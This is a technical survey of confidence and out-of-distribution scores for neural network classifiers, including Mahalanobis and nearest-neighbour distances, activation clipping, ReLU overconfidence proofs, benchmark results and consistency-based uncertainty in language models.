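If an input differs from a class mean by u in the first feature and v in the second, its Mahalanobis distance from that mean is 0.625u² − 0.75uv + 0.625v². The inputs (3, 3) and (3, −3) are both at a Euclidean distance of 4.24 from A's mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 4.5 and 18, because class A varies more in the direction of (3, 3). Both inputs are farther from B, at 52 and 20.5, so their confidence scores are the negatives of their distances from A, −4.5 and −18.

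Lee and colleagues justify the formula with a model in which the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and all classes share the covariance S. In this model, the score ranks inputs by their probability density under the nearest class. The model also implies that the class probabilities are a softmax of linear functions of the features, as in a network's last layer, but a softmax layer doesn't prove that the features are Gaussian. As indirect evidence that they are, Lee and colleagues assigned images to the class with the nearest mean, by Mahalanobis distance, and matched the softmax layer's accuracy.

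The distance also adds information to softmax, whose probabilities in this model depend only on the differences between the distances to the classes. A's mean is at distance 0 from A and 62.5 from B, while the input (30, 50) is at distance 1,000 from A and 1,062.5 from B. Both differences are 62.5, so softmax gives A the same probability for both inputs, although the second is far from all the training data.

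On a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, FPR95 was 67.5% for the maximum softmax probability and 45.5% for the Mahalanobis score. Changing each image slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class, then scoring it again, lowered FPR95 to 7.7%, because the change raised the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones.

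House numbers look very different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. The distance is less useful when unfamiliar images resemble the training data, a problem that Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, traced to the many directions that it adds up. They gave CIFAR-10 images to a network trained on CIFAR-100. The 120 directions in which the features varied most separated the two sets well. The remaining directions gave similar values for both sets, but contributed so much to the total that they obscured the difference. Ren and colleagues' remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance d₀ to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features regardless of class:

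relative d_c(h) = d_c(h) − d₀(h)

In the example, the overall mean is (5, 0) and the overall covariance is [27.5, 1.5; 1.5, 2.5].

| Features | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to overall mean | Relative distance to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), A's mean | 0 | 62.5 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| (3, 3) | 4.5 | 52 | 4.14 | 0.36 |
| (3, −3) | 18 | 20.5 | 3.60 | 14.40 |
| (3, 5) | 10 | 72.5 | 10.94 | −0.94 |

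The input (3, 5) is at distance 10 from A, but it has the same relative distance as A's mean because it departs from A in a direction that doesn't help to tell A from B. The subtraction is useful if such directions contain only noise. However, (30, 50) also has a relative distance of −0.94, so the subtraction removes the information that the plain distance had added to softmax.

On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the relative distance raised AUROC from 74.9 to 81.0, only slightly above the 80.1 of the maximum softmax probability. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the plain distance did better, with an AUROC of 94.4 against 93.1 for the relative distance. They suggest that fine-tuning makes most features useful for telling classes apart, which leaves less noise to subtract.

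Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found a different reason for uneven results. They tested the Mahalanobis score with two pretrained transformers on NINCO, a manually checked set of unfamiliar images. The score accepted 58.2% of the images as familiar with SwinV2-B, the more accurate model, and 31.3% with the other. If features were Gaussian with a shared covariance, feature vectors of about a thousand entries would have nearly constant lengths. SwinV2-B's lengths varied widely, both within and between classes, and short vectors got small distances whether or not the image was familiar. The score can therefore miss even a plain black image, because the image produces weak activations and so a short feature vector.

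Müller and Hein's solution is to divide every feature vector by its length, h/‖h‖, before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. This lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. The model was also tested on 17 kinds of artificial noise image. Its FPR95 was at least 10% on ten of them before normalisation and on none afterwards. Normalisation made little difference to transformers whose feature lengths were already well behaved.

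### Distance to individual training images

Nearest-neighbour scores avoid the Gaussian assumption by keeping all the training features. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a statistical test of normality to each class's features, and the features failed it. Their score normalises the features, sorts the stored training vectors by distance to the new one, and uses the distance to the k-th nearest:

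confidence = −‖h/‖h‖ − h₍ₖ₎/‖h₍ₖ₎‖‖

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the score ranks inputs by their angle to the k-th neighbour. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to individual unusual training images. Sun and colleagues chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10 with 512 features, the method stores 25.6 million numbers, compared with about 267,000 for the Mahalanobis means and covariance. Search software can still find the neighbours in milliseconds.

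With the same CIFAR-10 network and five sets of unfamiliar images, average FPR95 was 57.7% for the maximum softmax probability, 38.0% for energy, 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance and 29.2% for the nearest-neighbour score. FPR95 for the Mahalanobis distance varied widely, from 6.0% on iSUN to 83.5% on photographs of places. The nearest-neighbour score varied less, from 18.5% to 47.8%, but it still relies on unfamiliar inputs ending up far from the training features, which training does not guarantee.

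Trust Score also uses distances to training examples, but its purpose is to judge whether the predicted class is right. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, first remove a fraction of each class's training examples that lie in sparse regions, since these may be outliers. They then compute

trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

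where the distance to a class is the distance to its nearest remaining example. A ratio below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one. If the classifier from the earlier example predicts A for (3, 3), the nearest A example is 1.41 away and the nearest B example 6.32 away, so the trust score is 4.5. For (3, −3) the distances are 2.83 and 5.10, and the score is 1.8. If the classifier had predicted B for (3, −3), the score would be 0.55.

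The ratio is close to 1 both for an input far from every class and for an ordinary input halfway between two classes, so it doesn't measure unfamiliarity directly. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the data, a high trust score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. An answer with a high score can still be wrong, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where the classes overlap. In their experiments, the trust score identified correct answers better than the classifier's own confidence did when the data had few or moderately many dimensions. The results were less clear in high dimensions, where the choice of layer for computing the distances mattered.

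### A logit for the unexplained part of the features

Wang and colleagues' virtual-logit matching, or ViM, combines features with logits. It assumes that the features of familiar images lie close to a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the feature space. The method has four steps:

1. Shift the origin of the features to o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the output weights, so that the logits no longer need the offset b.
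2. Find the D directions in which the shifted training features are largest, and call the space that they span the principal subspace.
3. For a new input, take the part r of its shifted features that lies outside the principal subspace, called the residual.
4. Multiply the residual's length by a constant α to make a virtual logit, add it to the real logits, and apply softmax. The probability of the virtual class is the score, and a higher value means a less familiar input.

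The constant α is the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual length. It scales the virtual logit, which might otherwise be too small or too large to affect the softmax sensibly. The method stores the subspace, the origin and α. The user chooses D, the number of dimensions in the subspace. *In or Out?* (2023), which introduced the NINCO images, set D to 1,000 for feature vectors with at least 2,048 entries, as Wang and colleagues had suggested, and lower for shorter vectors.

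Suppose that two images both have logits (5, 1, 0), but their virtual logits are 3 and 7. All output-layer scores are the same for both. ViM gives them 0.12 and 0.88, so the second image appears much less familiar. The ranking is the same as that of

α‖r‖ − log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

which is the virtual logit plus the energy. The residual contains no information about which class the image resembles, while the energy does. Wang and colleagues found that feature-only scores did worse on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs that requires fine distinctions between classes, and better on textures. On a network called BiT, the combined score averaged an AUROC of 90.9 over four sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 86.6 for the best alternative.

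### Clipping and pruning activations

Other methods change the features before computing the logits, then use an ordinary output-layer score such as energy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) classifies these as model enhancement methods because they modify activations at inference without changing the trained weights.

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, noticed that unfamiliar images produced very large values in a few units of ResNet-50's last hidden layer, while the average activations on familiar images were nearly uniform across units. ReAct therefore caps each feature at a constant c:

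h̄ᵢ = min(hᵢ, c)

Suppose a class's logit is the sum of three features, and features are clipped at c = 1. An unfamiliar image with features (0.5, 0.2, 5) has a logit of 5.7 before clipping and 1.7 after. A familiar image with features (0.9, 0.8, 1.0) keeps its logit of 2.7. Clipping therefore makes the familiar image's logit the larger of the two.

Sun, Guo and Li set c at the 90th percentile of activations on familiar data, a value they chose using images of random noise. On ResNet-50, clipping reduced the energy score's average FPR95 from 58.4% to 31.4%. It also lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this by using the original features to choose the answer. Clipping too many activations was worse than no clipping, with FPR95 rising to 74.6% at the 65th percentile.

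ASH, the method in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), removes most of an input's activations, adjusts the rest slightly and then computes the energy score. *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) instead ranks the output layer's weights by how much they contribute and computes the logits from only the most important ones. Sun and Li argue that the remaining weights mostly add noise on unfamiliar inputs, so removing them makes the logits vary less. These methods assume that unfamiliar inputs have a particular activation pattern, and whether they do depends on how the network was trained.

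### Combining several layers

The last hidden layer mainly keeps information useful for classification, while earlier layers retain more information about texture and style. Lee and colleagues found that Mahalanobis scores from earlier layers often separated unfamiliar images better than scores from the last layer did. They then used a weighted sum of the scores from all layers, with weights fitted by logistic regression. In the house-number test, this raised AUROC from 93.9 to 98.4 without changing the images.

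The logistic regression needs examples of what it should detect, so the combined score is no longer a fixed formula. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish two versions of the method. In one, the unfamiliar examples used for fitting come from the same dataset as the test images, and they treat this version as an upper bound on performance. In the other, the examples come from a different dataset, as they would in practice.

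MACS, a method by Capelli and colleagues, works on each chosen layer separately. It compresses the layer's input to a short vector, sorts these vectors into clusters, and uses the training images to work out which classes tend to appear in each cluster. This gives an estimate of the class probabilities for each layer. MACS stacks the estimates into a map and compares it with the typical map for the predicted class. If the network classifies an image as a cat but its earlier layers resemble those of trucks, the image should get low confidence. Capelli and colleagues report that MACS did better than existing methods on misclassified, unfamiliar and deliberately manipulated images, using VGG16 and a vision transformer.

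A simpler approach is to join the features of two layers and compute one distance. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) joined features from a middle and a late layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, normalised the result and computed Mahalanobis distances. Adding a training loss that pulls each class's features closer to their mean improved classification but lowered average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.948 to 0.937, so tighter clusters do not always improve distance scores. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.897, but this comparison is less informative because Ray's system also included a small model trained on 5,000 house-number images, and the test included other house-number images.

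### Activations with a variance

Distances can also be part of the network's own computation. In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) replace the activation function φ in a chosen layer with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For each input to the layer, the process gives a mean and a variance. They fit the process to cached layer inputs from the training data, with φ's outputs as the observed values.

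The process starts from φ as its prior mean and then observes values that equal φ exactly. Nothing needs correcting, so the mean remains φ everywhere and the network's predictions don't change. The variance for a new input z* does depend on the cached inputs:

variance(z*) = k(z*, z*) − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

Here k(·,·) measures the similarity of two inputs, the vector k holds the similarities between z* and the cached inputs, K holds those among the cached inputs, and σ² is a small constant for numerical stability. With a single cached input, the similarity function exp(−distance²/2) and σ² = 0, the variance is 0 at the cached input, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. It never exceeds 1, so very distant inputs all get nearly the same variance.

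An exact calculation with a large cache would be too slow, so Bergna and colleagues replace the cache with cluster centres and use only the 50 nearest to each input. Using fewer points can only increase the process's variance. The variance then passes through the later layers, where a linear layer multiplies it by the squared weights and an activation function multiplies it by its own squared slope. A single pass through the network therefore gives a variance for the output. Bergna and colleagues report that their method matched or beat other methods that need no retraining, in both calibration and out-of-distribution detection, on tasks that included image classification and language modelling.

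Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, changes the softmax itself, for text classifiers built on language models:

pᵢ = (2 + q)^(d·zᵢ) / Σₖ (2 + q)^(d·zₖ)

Here, q is the number of closest training examples, taken in order, that have the predicted label and were classified correctly, and d falls from 1 to 0 as the nearest training example gets farther away. With logits (2, 0) and d = 1, the top probability is 0.80 when q = 0 and 0.99 when q = 8. If d falls to 0.1 with q = 8, the top probability is 0.61, and at d = 0 all classes are equally likely. Unlike the plain distance scores, this method trains a small network on top of the language model to produce the features and logits, so it lies between fixed scores and learned estimators.

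### Where the benchmarks stand

OpenOOD is the standard collection of tests for these scores. It divides unfamiliar images into near ones, which resemble the training classes, and far ones, which don't. According to *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), the familiar images come from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and the networks range from ResNet-18 to transformers.

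Müller and Hein compared scores on 44 pretrained ImageNet classifiers with five of OpenOOD's sets of unfamiliar images. The table gives average FPR95 in per cent, along with the results for two of the classifiers:

| Score | Mean of 44 classifiers | SwinV2-B | ResNet-50, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7 | 43.4 | 54.0 |
| Energy | 53.0 | 35.5 | 47.3 |
| Energy with ReAct | 51.0 | 30.9 | 42.1 |
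| ASH | 90.7 | 77.0 | 40.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9 | 40.0 | 47.0 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 35.7 | 72.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 41.6 | 95.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 36.9 | 90.2 |
| Normalised Mahalanobis | 34.9 | 26.7 | 44.5 |
| Normalised relative Mahalanobis | 38.9 | 30.6 | 63.7 |

Normalised Mahalanobis distance had the lowest average and performed best on 30 of the 44 classifiers. ASH was almost as bad as random ranking on average, but performed best on the ResNet-50 in the last column, where the plain Mahalanobis distance was useless. ReAct was also inconsistent. On another ResNet-50, with 80.9% accuracy, it raised the FPR95 of energy from 95.9% to 99.4%, although the original ReAct experiments had also used a ResNet-50.

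The choice of classifier can matter more than the choice of score. The maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 27.0% on the most accurate of the 44 classifiers, a transformer with 90.1% accuracy, while the best score averaged 34.9% over all 44. Normalised Mahalanobis had an FPR95 of 17.7% on the same transformer.

Unfamiliar images that are near the training data remain hard to detect. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared twelve scores on Swin-T, a small transformer. The score it proposed had the lowest average FPR95, 39.2%, compared with 57.9% for the maximum softmax probability and 94.8% for ASH. The normalised relative Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 12.1% on iNaturalist, but on SSB-hard, a set of near images, even the best score accepted 70.0% of the images. Changing the covariance matrix can improve the Mahalanobis distance on near images.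 *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) raised its average AUROC on a ResNet-18 from 68.8 to 79.8 this way.

Some of the measured errors come from faults in the tests. Müller and Hein note that most OpenOOD sets contain images that belong to a training class, so a score that correctly accepts them is marked wrong. Wang and colleagues cite a "bubbly" texture that overlaps with ImageNet's "bubble" class. Normalising the Mahalanobis distance gave a larger advantage on NINCO, from which researchers had removed such images, than across all five sets (10.9 points compared with 7.6). Researchers are still developing better tests, such as *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark drawn from ImageNet's own validation images.

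### Errors on familiar images

A score that does well on these benchmarks may not be good at finding ordinary mistakes. Gogulapati tested this in ShiftGuard, using a ResNet-18 on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC for separating errors from correct answers was 0.923 for both maximum softmax probability and entropy, and 0.822 for the distance to the predicted class's average. The distance was still somewhat informative, with a mean of 0.71 for misclassified images and 0.56 for correctly classified ones.

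Gogulapati then fitted a logistic regression that combined the maximum softmax probability, entropy and distance. Its AUROC was 0.881, worse than that of the maximum softmax probability alone. Without distance, the combination reached 0.924, about the same as either remaining score alone. Adding distance hurt most among the most trusted answers. When the system accepted the 5,000 images with the highest confidence, 8 errors got through using entropy and 34 using the three-score combination. At 9,000 images, the counts were 281 and 286.

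The regression could have avoided this loss by giving the distance no weight, but it had few errors to learn from and was trained to estimate error probabilities accurately, not to rank answers well. Gogulapati suggests that most correct answers have nearly identical softmax confidence, so even a small contribution from a noisy distance can reorder them. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

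The poorer ranking also made it harder to guarantee a low error rate. Gogulapati looked for thresholds at which a statistical upper bound on the error rate of accepted images was at most 5%. With 1,000 labelled images to check the thresholds, entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images, the three-part combination 80.6% and distance alone 62.0%. With 250 labelled images, entropy accepted 70.8%, but no threshold met the 5% limit for the combination or for distance alone.

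These results come from one dataset, one architecture and one training run. Resampling the test images showed that the combination's deficit was much larger than chance differences between test sets would explain, but it couldn't show whether another training run would give the same result. The distance was also simpler than the ones above. It scales each feature separately and ignores correlations, so it would give the same score to (3, 3) and (3, −3) in the earlier example. Gogulapati used no shifted images, despite the name ShiftGuard, so the experiment doesn't show whether distance helps when the data change.

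## Which failures a fixed score cannot see

Gogulapati's logistic regression combined the maximum softmax probability, the entropy and a feature distance, yet it ranked errors worse than entropy alone. The distance may have contained no information about errors beyond what entropy provides, or the regression may have failed to use that information. Telling which requires knowing the best ranking that any score could produce from the same activations.

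### The best possible ranking

Suppose that a score can use only the features h. The best it can do is to rank inputs by P(wrong | h), the share of wrong answers among all inputs with those features, and give the highest confidence where that share is lowest. This follows from a lemma about choosing between two hypotheses that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, apply it to the hypotheses "this answer is right" and "this answer is wrong". Let p_right(h) and p_wrong(h) be the densities of the features among right and wrong answers. For any share of right answers that a system is willing to reject, it accepts the fewest wrong ones by answering only when

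p_right(h) / p_wrong(h) ≥ threshold

The reason is simple. If a rule accepts some inputs where this ratio is low and rejects others where it is high, then swapping two such groups with equal numbers of right answers lets fewer wrong answers through. With r as the network's overall error rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(wrong | h) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − r)/r) · p_right(h)/p_wrong(h))

This falls as the ratio rises, so the two give the same ranking. Kalita and Singh use the lemma to show that no other score computed from the same quantities can have a higher AUROC.

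The ideal score, P(wrong | h), depends on which activations h are available. Logits are a function of the features, so the best ranking from the logits can equal the best ranking from the features but never beat it. P(wrong | h) is the fraction of inputs with activations h that the network gets wrong, so it can change when the inputs change, even if the network stays the same.

Under Chow's rule, the maximum softmax probability is an ideal confidence score when the softmax output matches the true class probabilities. Heng and Soh prove that a weaker condition is enough: for every input, the score must equal the probability that the answer is right. Calibration doesn't guarantee even this, because it concerns averages over many answers.

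A distance score at best estimates how common an input's features are, whereas the ideal score compares how common they are among right answers with how common they are among wrong ones. Heng and Soh therefore compute one distance to the training images that the network classified correctly and another to those it misclassified, and use the difference. This requires labels for right and wrong answers, so the result is a learned estimator.

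Even with the ideal score, a selective classifier accepts some errors. Rabanser and Papernot compare real selective classifiers with a perfect ordering, which puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one. They divide the gap into five parts: unpredictable labels, the classifier's limited capacity, ranking errors, chance variation in finite samples, and a remainder due to implementation or distribution shift. Ranking errors are the part that a better score can reduce. Recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order does not reduce them, according to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis containing the same analysis.

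### Four premises

The case for training an estimator on right and wrong answers rests on four premises:

1. The activations carry a sign of failure.
2. The fixed score ignores that sign.
3. A trained model can find it.
4. The sign means the same thing on new data.

A learned estimator cannot detect a failure that leaves no sign in the activations, and it can at best match a fixed score that already makes full use of the sign. Even when the first two premises hold, an estimator can fail on the third or fourth, which concern training and transfer.

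*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) introduces a way to estimate the grouping loss, which tests the first two premises together. The method takes inputs with the same confidence, divides them into regions according to their features, and compares accuracy across the regions. If confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.7, but accuracy is 0.6 in one region and 0.8 in another, the features contain information about errors that the score doesn't use. The estimate is a lower bound on the grouping loss because accuracy can also vary within a region. Placing slightly different confidence values in one bin would create false differences, so the method subtracts an estimate of that effect. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found unused information in pretrained image and language models, especially under distribution shift.

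Some plausible signs of error fail this kind of test. Kalita and Singh measured how far an image's logits move after small changes such as a slight rotation or blur. Answers with more movement were more often wrong, but mainly because they had small logit margins, which the output already shows. When the comparison was limited to right and wrong answers with nearly the same margin, the size of the movement separated them on clean images with an AUROC of only 0.515, about chance level.

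### One direction out of 768

Calculus shows how the maximum softmax probability can miss information in the features. If the network predicts class k, and wⱼ is the row of output weights for class j, the gradient of the score with respect to the features is

∇ₕ max p = pₖ (wₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ wⱼ)

To first order, a small change in the features affects the score only through its component along a single vector, the score's gradient with respect to the features. If the change is at right angles to the gradient, any effect on the score shrinks faster than the change itself.

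For example, suppose a network with two features and three classes has weight rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) and no offsets. At h = (2, 0) the logits are 2, 0 and −2, the score is 0.867 and the gradient is (0.129, −0.088). Moving the features by a distance of 1 along the gradient raises the score to 0.962. Moving them the same distance at right angles to the gradient lowers the score only to 0.848.

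In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) apply the argument to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 features. At any input, the model's maximum softmax probability is insensitive to first order in 767 of the 768 dimensions. This holds only locally, because the gradient's direction changes from one input to the next, and large changes at right angles to the gradient can still move the score.

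Information can be lost at two points. The first is the output layer, as when Gogulapati's network turns 512 features into 10 logits. The second is the formula that reduces the logits to one number. ViT-B/16 has 1,000 output classes and only 768 features, so its output weights can preserve the features completely. If they do, someone who knew the weights could calculate h exactly from the logits. The information is then lost only in the formula, and a different function of the same logits could still use it.

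The figure of 767 is weak evidence about the quality of the score, because every smooth score that produces one number has one gradient direction at each input, including the ideal one, P(wrong | h). A linear probe trained on 768 features is even more restricted, since its direction is the same for every input. The problem arises when the score's direction differs from the direction in which the error rate changes. Shin and Kim accordingly claim only a necessary condition: an added signal can complement the maximum softmax probability only if it varies in directions that leave this score unchanged. They leave the choice of direction to experiment, and report that distances reflecting the separation between classes are mostly redundant with softmax confidence when the two are combined.

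### Certainty far from the training data

Softmax confidence can also rise when it should fall. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks becomes almost certain of its answers on inputs far enough from all the training data. These networks use the ReLU function, max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

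The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input x. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the whole network reduces to a linear formula with an offset, z = V·x + a. The input space therefore divides into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it.

Now multiply x by a growing number α, so that the input moves away from the origin in a straight line. Because there are finitely many regions and the line can't return to any of them, it eventually stays in one region for good. There, the gap between the logit of the leading class k and that of any other class j is

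dⱼ = α·(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

where vⱼ is row j of V. The leading class is the one with the largest vₖ·x, so the first term is positive and grows in proportion to α. Since the maximum softmax probability equals 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)), it approaches 1. With two classes and a gap of 0.3α − 2, for instance, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 10, 0.98 at α = 20 and 0.99995 at α = 40. The argument needs the rows of V to differ, and it holds for almost every direction x.

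Changing the output-layer formula doesn't stop confidence from rising as α increases. A temperature divides every logit gap by a constant, which only delays the rise. The logit margin is one of these growing gaps, and entropy falls to zero as they grow. A plain Mahalanobis distance would usually detect the problem, because features generally grow along a fixed line and the distance grows with them. Dividing the features by their length improved the Mahalanobis score on ordinary benchmarks, but it removes this growth in distance because the normalised features converge to a fixed point.

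Real images cannot move arbitrarily far away, because their pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to multiply images of random noise before a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they clipped the scaled noise images for the CIFAR-10 network back to the valid pixel range, 99.9% of them still got a confidence above 95%. On the same network, average confidence was 0.83 for ordinary noise images and 0.95 for real test images. Noise images altered to raise confidence reached 1.00.

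Training networks to give low confidence on noise, and on the nearby images that receive the highest confidence, reduced the problem. Average confidence on the altered noise fell to 0.11 for CIFAR-10, and test error didn't rise. The factor needed for 99.9% confidence increased from 8.1 to 45.3, so high confidence was still possible, but only farther away. Changing the architecture gives a firmer guarantee. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the output and proves that, in ReLU networks, this class eventually dominates the original ones far from the data.

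The problem persists in networks without such a modification. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, generated two-dimensional points from two overlapping classes so they could compute the true class probabilities exactly. They tested four kinds of neural network method designed to estimate uncertainty, including ensembles of separately trained networks, along with two statistical models. All six were reasonably well calibrated near the data. Far from the data, the neural methods gave probabilities close to 1 and reported almost no uncertainty, while a Gaussian process classifier stayed near 0.5. Replacing ReLU with tanh, a function with bounded output, helped in only some runs.

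Hein's theorem covers networks built from linear layers, ReLU-type functions and pooling. It doesn't cover transformers, whose attention layers multiply activations together.

### Why softmax confidence still works fairly well

Softmax confidence detects unfamiliar images better than chance, although the theorem suggests it should not. Its AUROC ranges from 75% to 99% across datasets and architectures, and methods built for the purpose typically add only 1 to 5 points. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) offers two explanations for this gap between theory and practice.

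One failure that a fixed score cannot detect comes from the arrangement of the output weights. Training tends to give the classes weight vectors of similar length, spread evenly in all directions. This leaves a large region of feature space between the classes where confidence is low, so unfamiliar inputs are more likely to fall there. When Pearce and colleagues fixed the weights in less even arrangements, accuracy stayed at about 99.5%, but the networks detected unfamiliar images less well.

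The other explanation is that deep networks act as filters. Their later layers respond to the patterns that distinguish the training classes, and an unrelated image rarely contains the usual combination of them. Its features therefore tend to be smaller or to point in an unusual direction. If the weight vectors have length 1 and are perfectly evenly spread, and if the features lean equally away from all the classes except the leading one, confidence reduces to

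max p = 1 / (1 + (K − 1)·exp(−‖h‖·(1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

Here K is the number of classes, ‖h‖ is the length of the feature vector, and θ is its angle to the nearest weight vector. With ten classes, a feature vector of length 10 and cos θ = 0.9 gives a confidence of 0.9996. Halving the length lowers it to 0.95, and so does reducing cos θ to 0.4. Making both changes lowers it to 0.59.

Pearce and colleagues argue that the usual two-dimensional pictures of overconfidence are misleading because such simple data give a network nothing to filter out. In two dimensions, the obvious way to make an unusual input is to scale up a normal one, which makes ReLU networks highly confident. The objection also applies to the Grefsrud experiment, although scientific measurements, unlike pixels, often have no upper limit. For a test in more dimensions, Pearce and colleagues fed about 100 million random black-and-white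 patterns to a network trained on small images of handwritten digits. The patterns that got the highest confidence contained visible traces of digits.

They also estimated how much each kind of failure lowers AUROC. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five image datasets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar images. Entropy had an average AUROC of 88.4%, and a density model fitted to the features had 92.6%. They attributed this 4.2-point gap mainly to confidence rising away from the data, though images that are ambiguous between classes also contribute. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points needed to reach 100% to overlap, meaning that familiar and unfamiliar images had the same features. For CIFAR-100, the gaps were 2.0 and 17.5 points. This split assumes that the density model is accurate, since any error in it would count as overlap.

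Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned had almost none of either problem, with an average AUROC of 99.5% for entropy. However, the networks in these tests had to tell apart satellite images, flowers, pets, bean leaves and images of cancer, which have little in common. The results don't show whether either problem occurs with unfamiliar images that resemble the training data.

### Errors that look like correct answers

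Softmax filtering helps when an unfamiliar input lacks the patterns the network uses, but errors on inputs that contain those patterns are harder to detect from the output.

A shortcut is a pattern that accompanies a class in the training data but isn't part of what defines it, such as grass in photographs of cows. If a network relies on grass, a photograph of a horse in a field can raise the "cow" logit as much as a real cow would, so the output looks the same as it would for a correct answer. The network's features may still record the grass, which would be a sign of possible failure that the confidence score doesn't use.

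Deliberate attacks exploit the output even more directly. Kalita and Singh changed CIFAR-10 images by small amounts calculated to make 14 networks give wrong answers, then measured how well various scores separated the altered images from clean ones:

| Score (AUROC, clean against attacked) | Change of up to 2/255 per pixel | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
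| Energy | 0.366 | 0.106 | 0.022 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Movement of the features after small image changes | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The two output-layer scores have AUROCs far below 0.5 because the attacks made the networks more confident in wrong answers than they were in right ones on clean images. Reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 0.023 into 0.977, so extreme confidence helps identify these errors. But a reversed score would be useless for ordinary errors, because they tend to have low confidence. The hidden-layer scores needed no reversal, which supports the first two premises for this kind of failure.

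These attacks were not designed to evade the detectors. In a further experiment, the attacker also tried to keep the network's answer stable under small image changes, the property one detector measured. That detector's AUROC fell to 0.09 at a change of 4/255, but only 6% of these attacks still produced a wrong answer, compared with 98% of the simpler ones.

Random noise, with no attacker involved, also inflated confidence. Across four kinds of noise, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.38. A score based on how the prediction changed when the image was slightly blurred detected errors with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the logit margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise.

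Such checks also miss some errors. In a set of retinal scans that Kalita and Singh used, 47% of the training images were normal and only 8% showed drusen, which are deposits under the retina. The test set had equal numbers of all four classes. A ResNet-18 with pretrained features recognised 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on the rest were as stable under small image changes as its other answers. Adjusting the logits for the true class frequencies raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%, averaged over all the networks tested. That correction relied on a fact about the whole test population, which cannot be read from the activations for one scan.

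Language models cause a similar error when they repeat the same wrong answer. Many confidence scores for generated text measure how much a model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. Semantic entropy, for example, groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups' probabilities. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. If it answers "Canberra" six times out of ten and "Sydney" four times, the entropy is 0.67. If it answers "Sydney" all ten times, the entropy is 0, the most confident score possible.

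Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, argue on these grounds that most current methods measure a model's consistency and do not reliably measure its correctness. They acknowledge that the methods do fairly well on standard benchmarks, so consistency evidently often accompanies correctness. But they object that benchmark averages hide the errors that a model makes consistently, which matter most in medicine or law.

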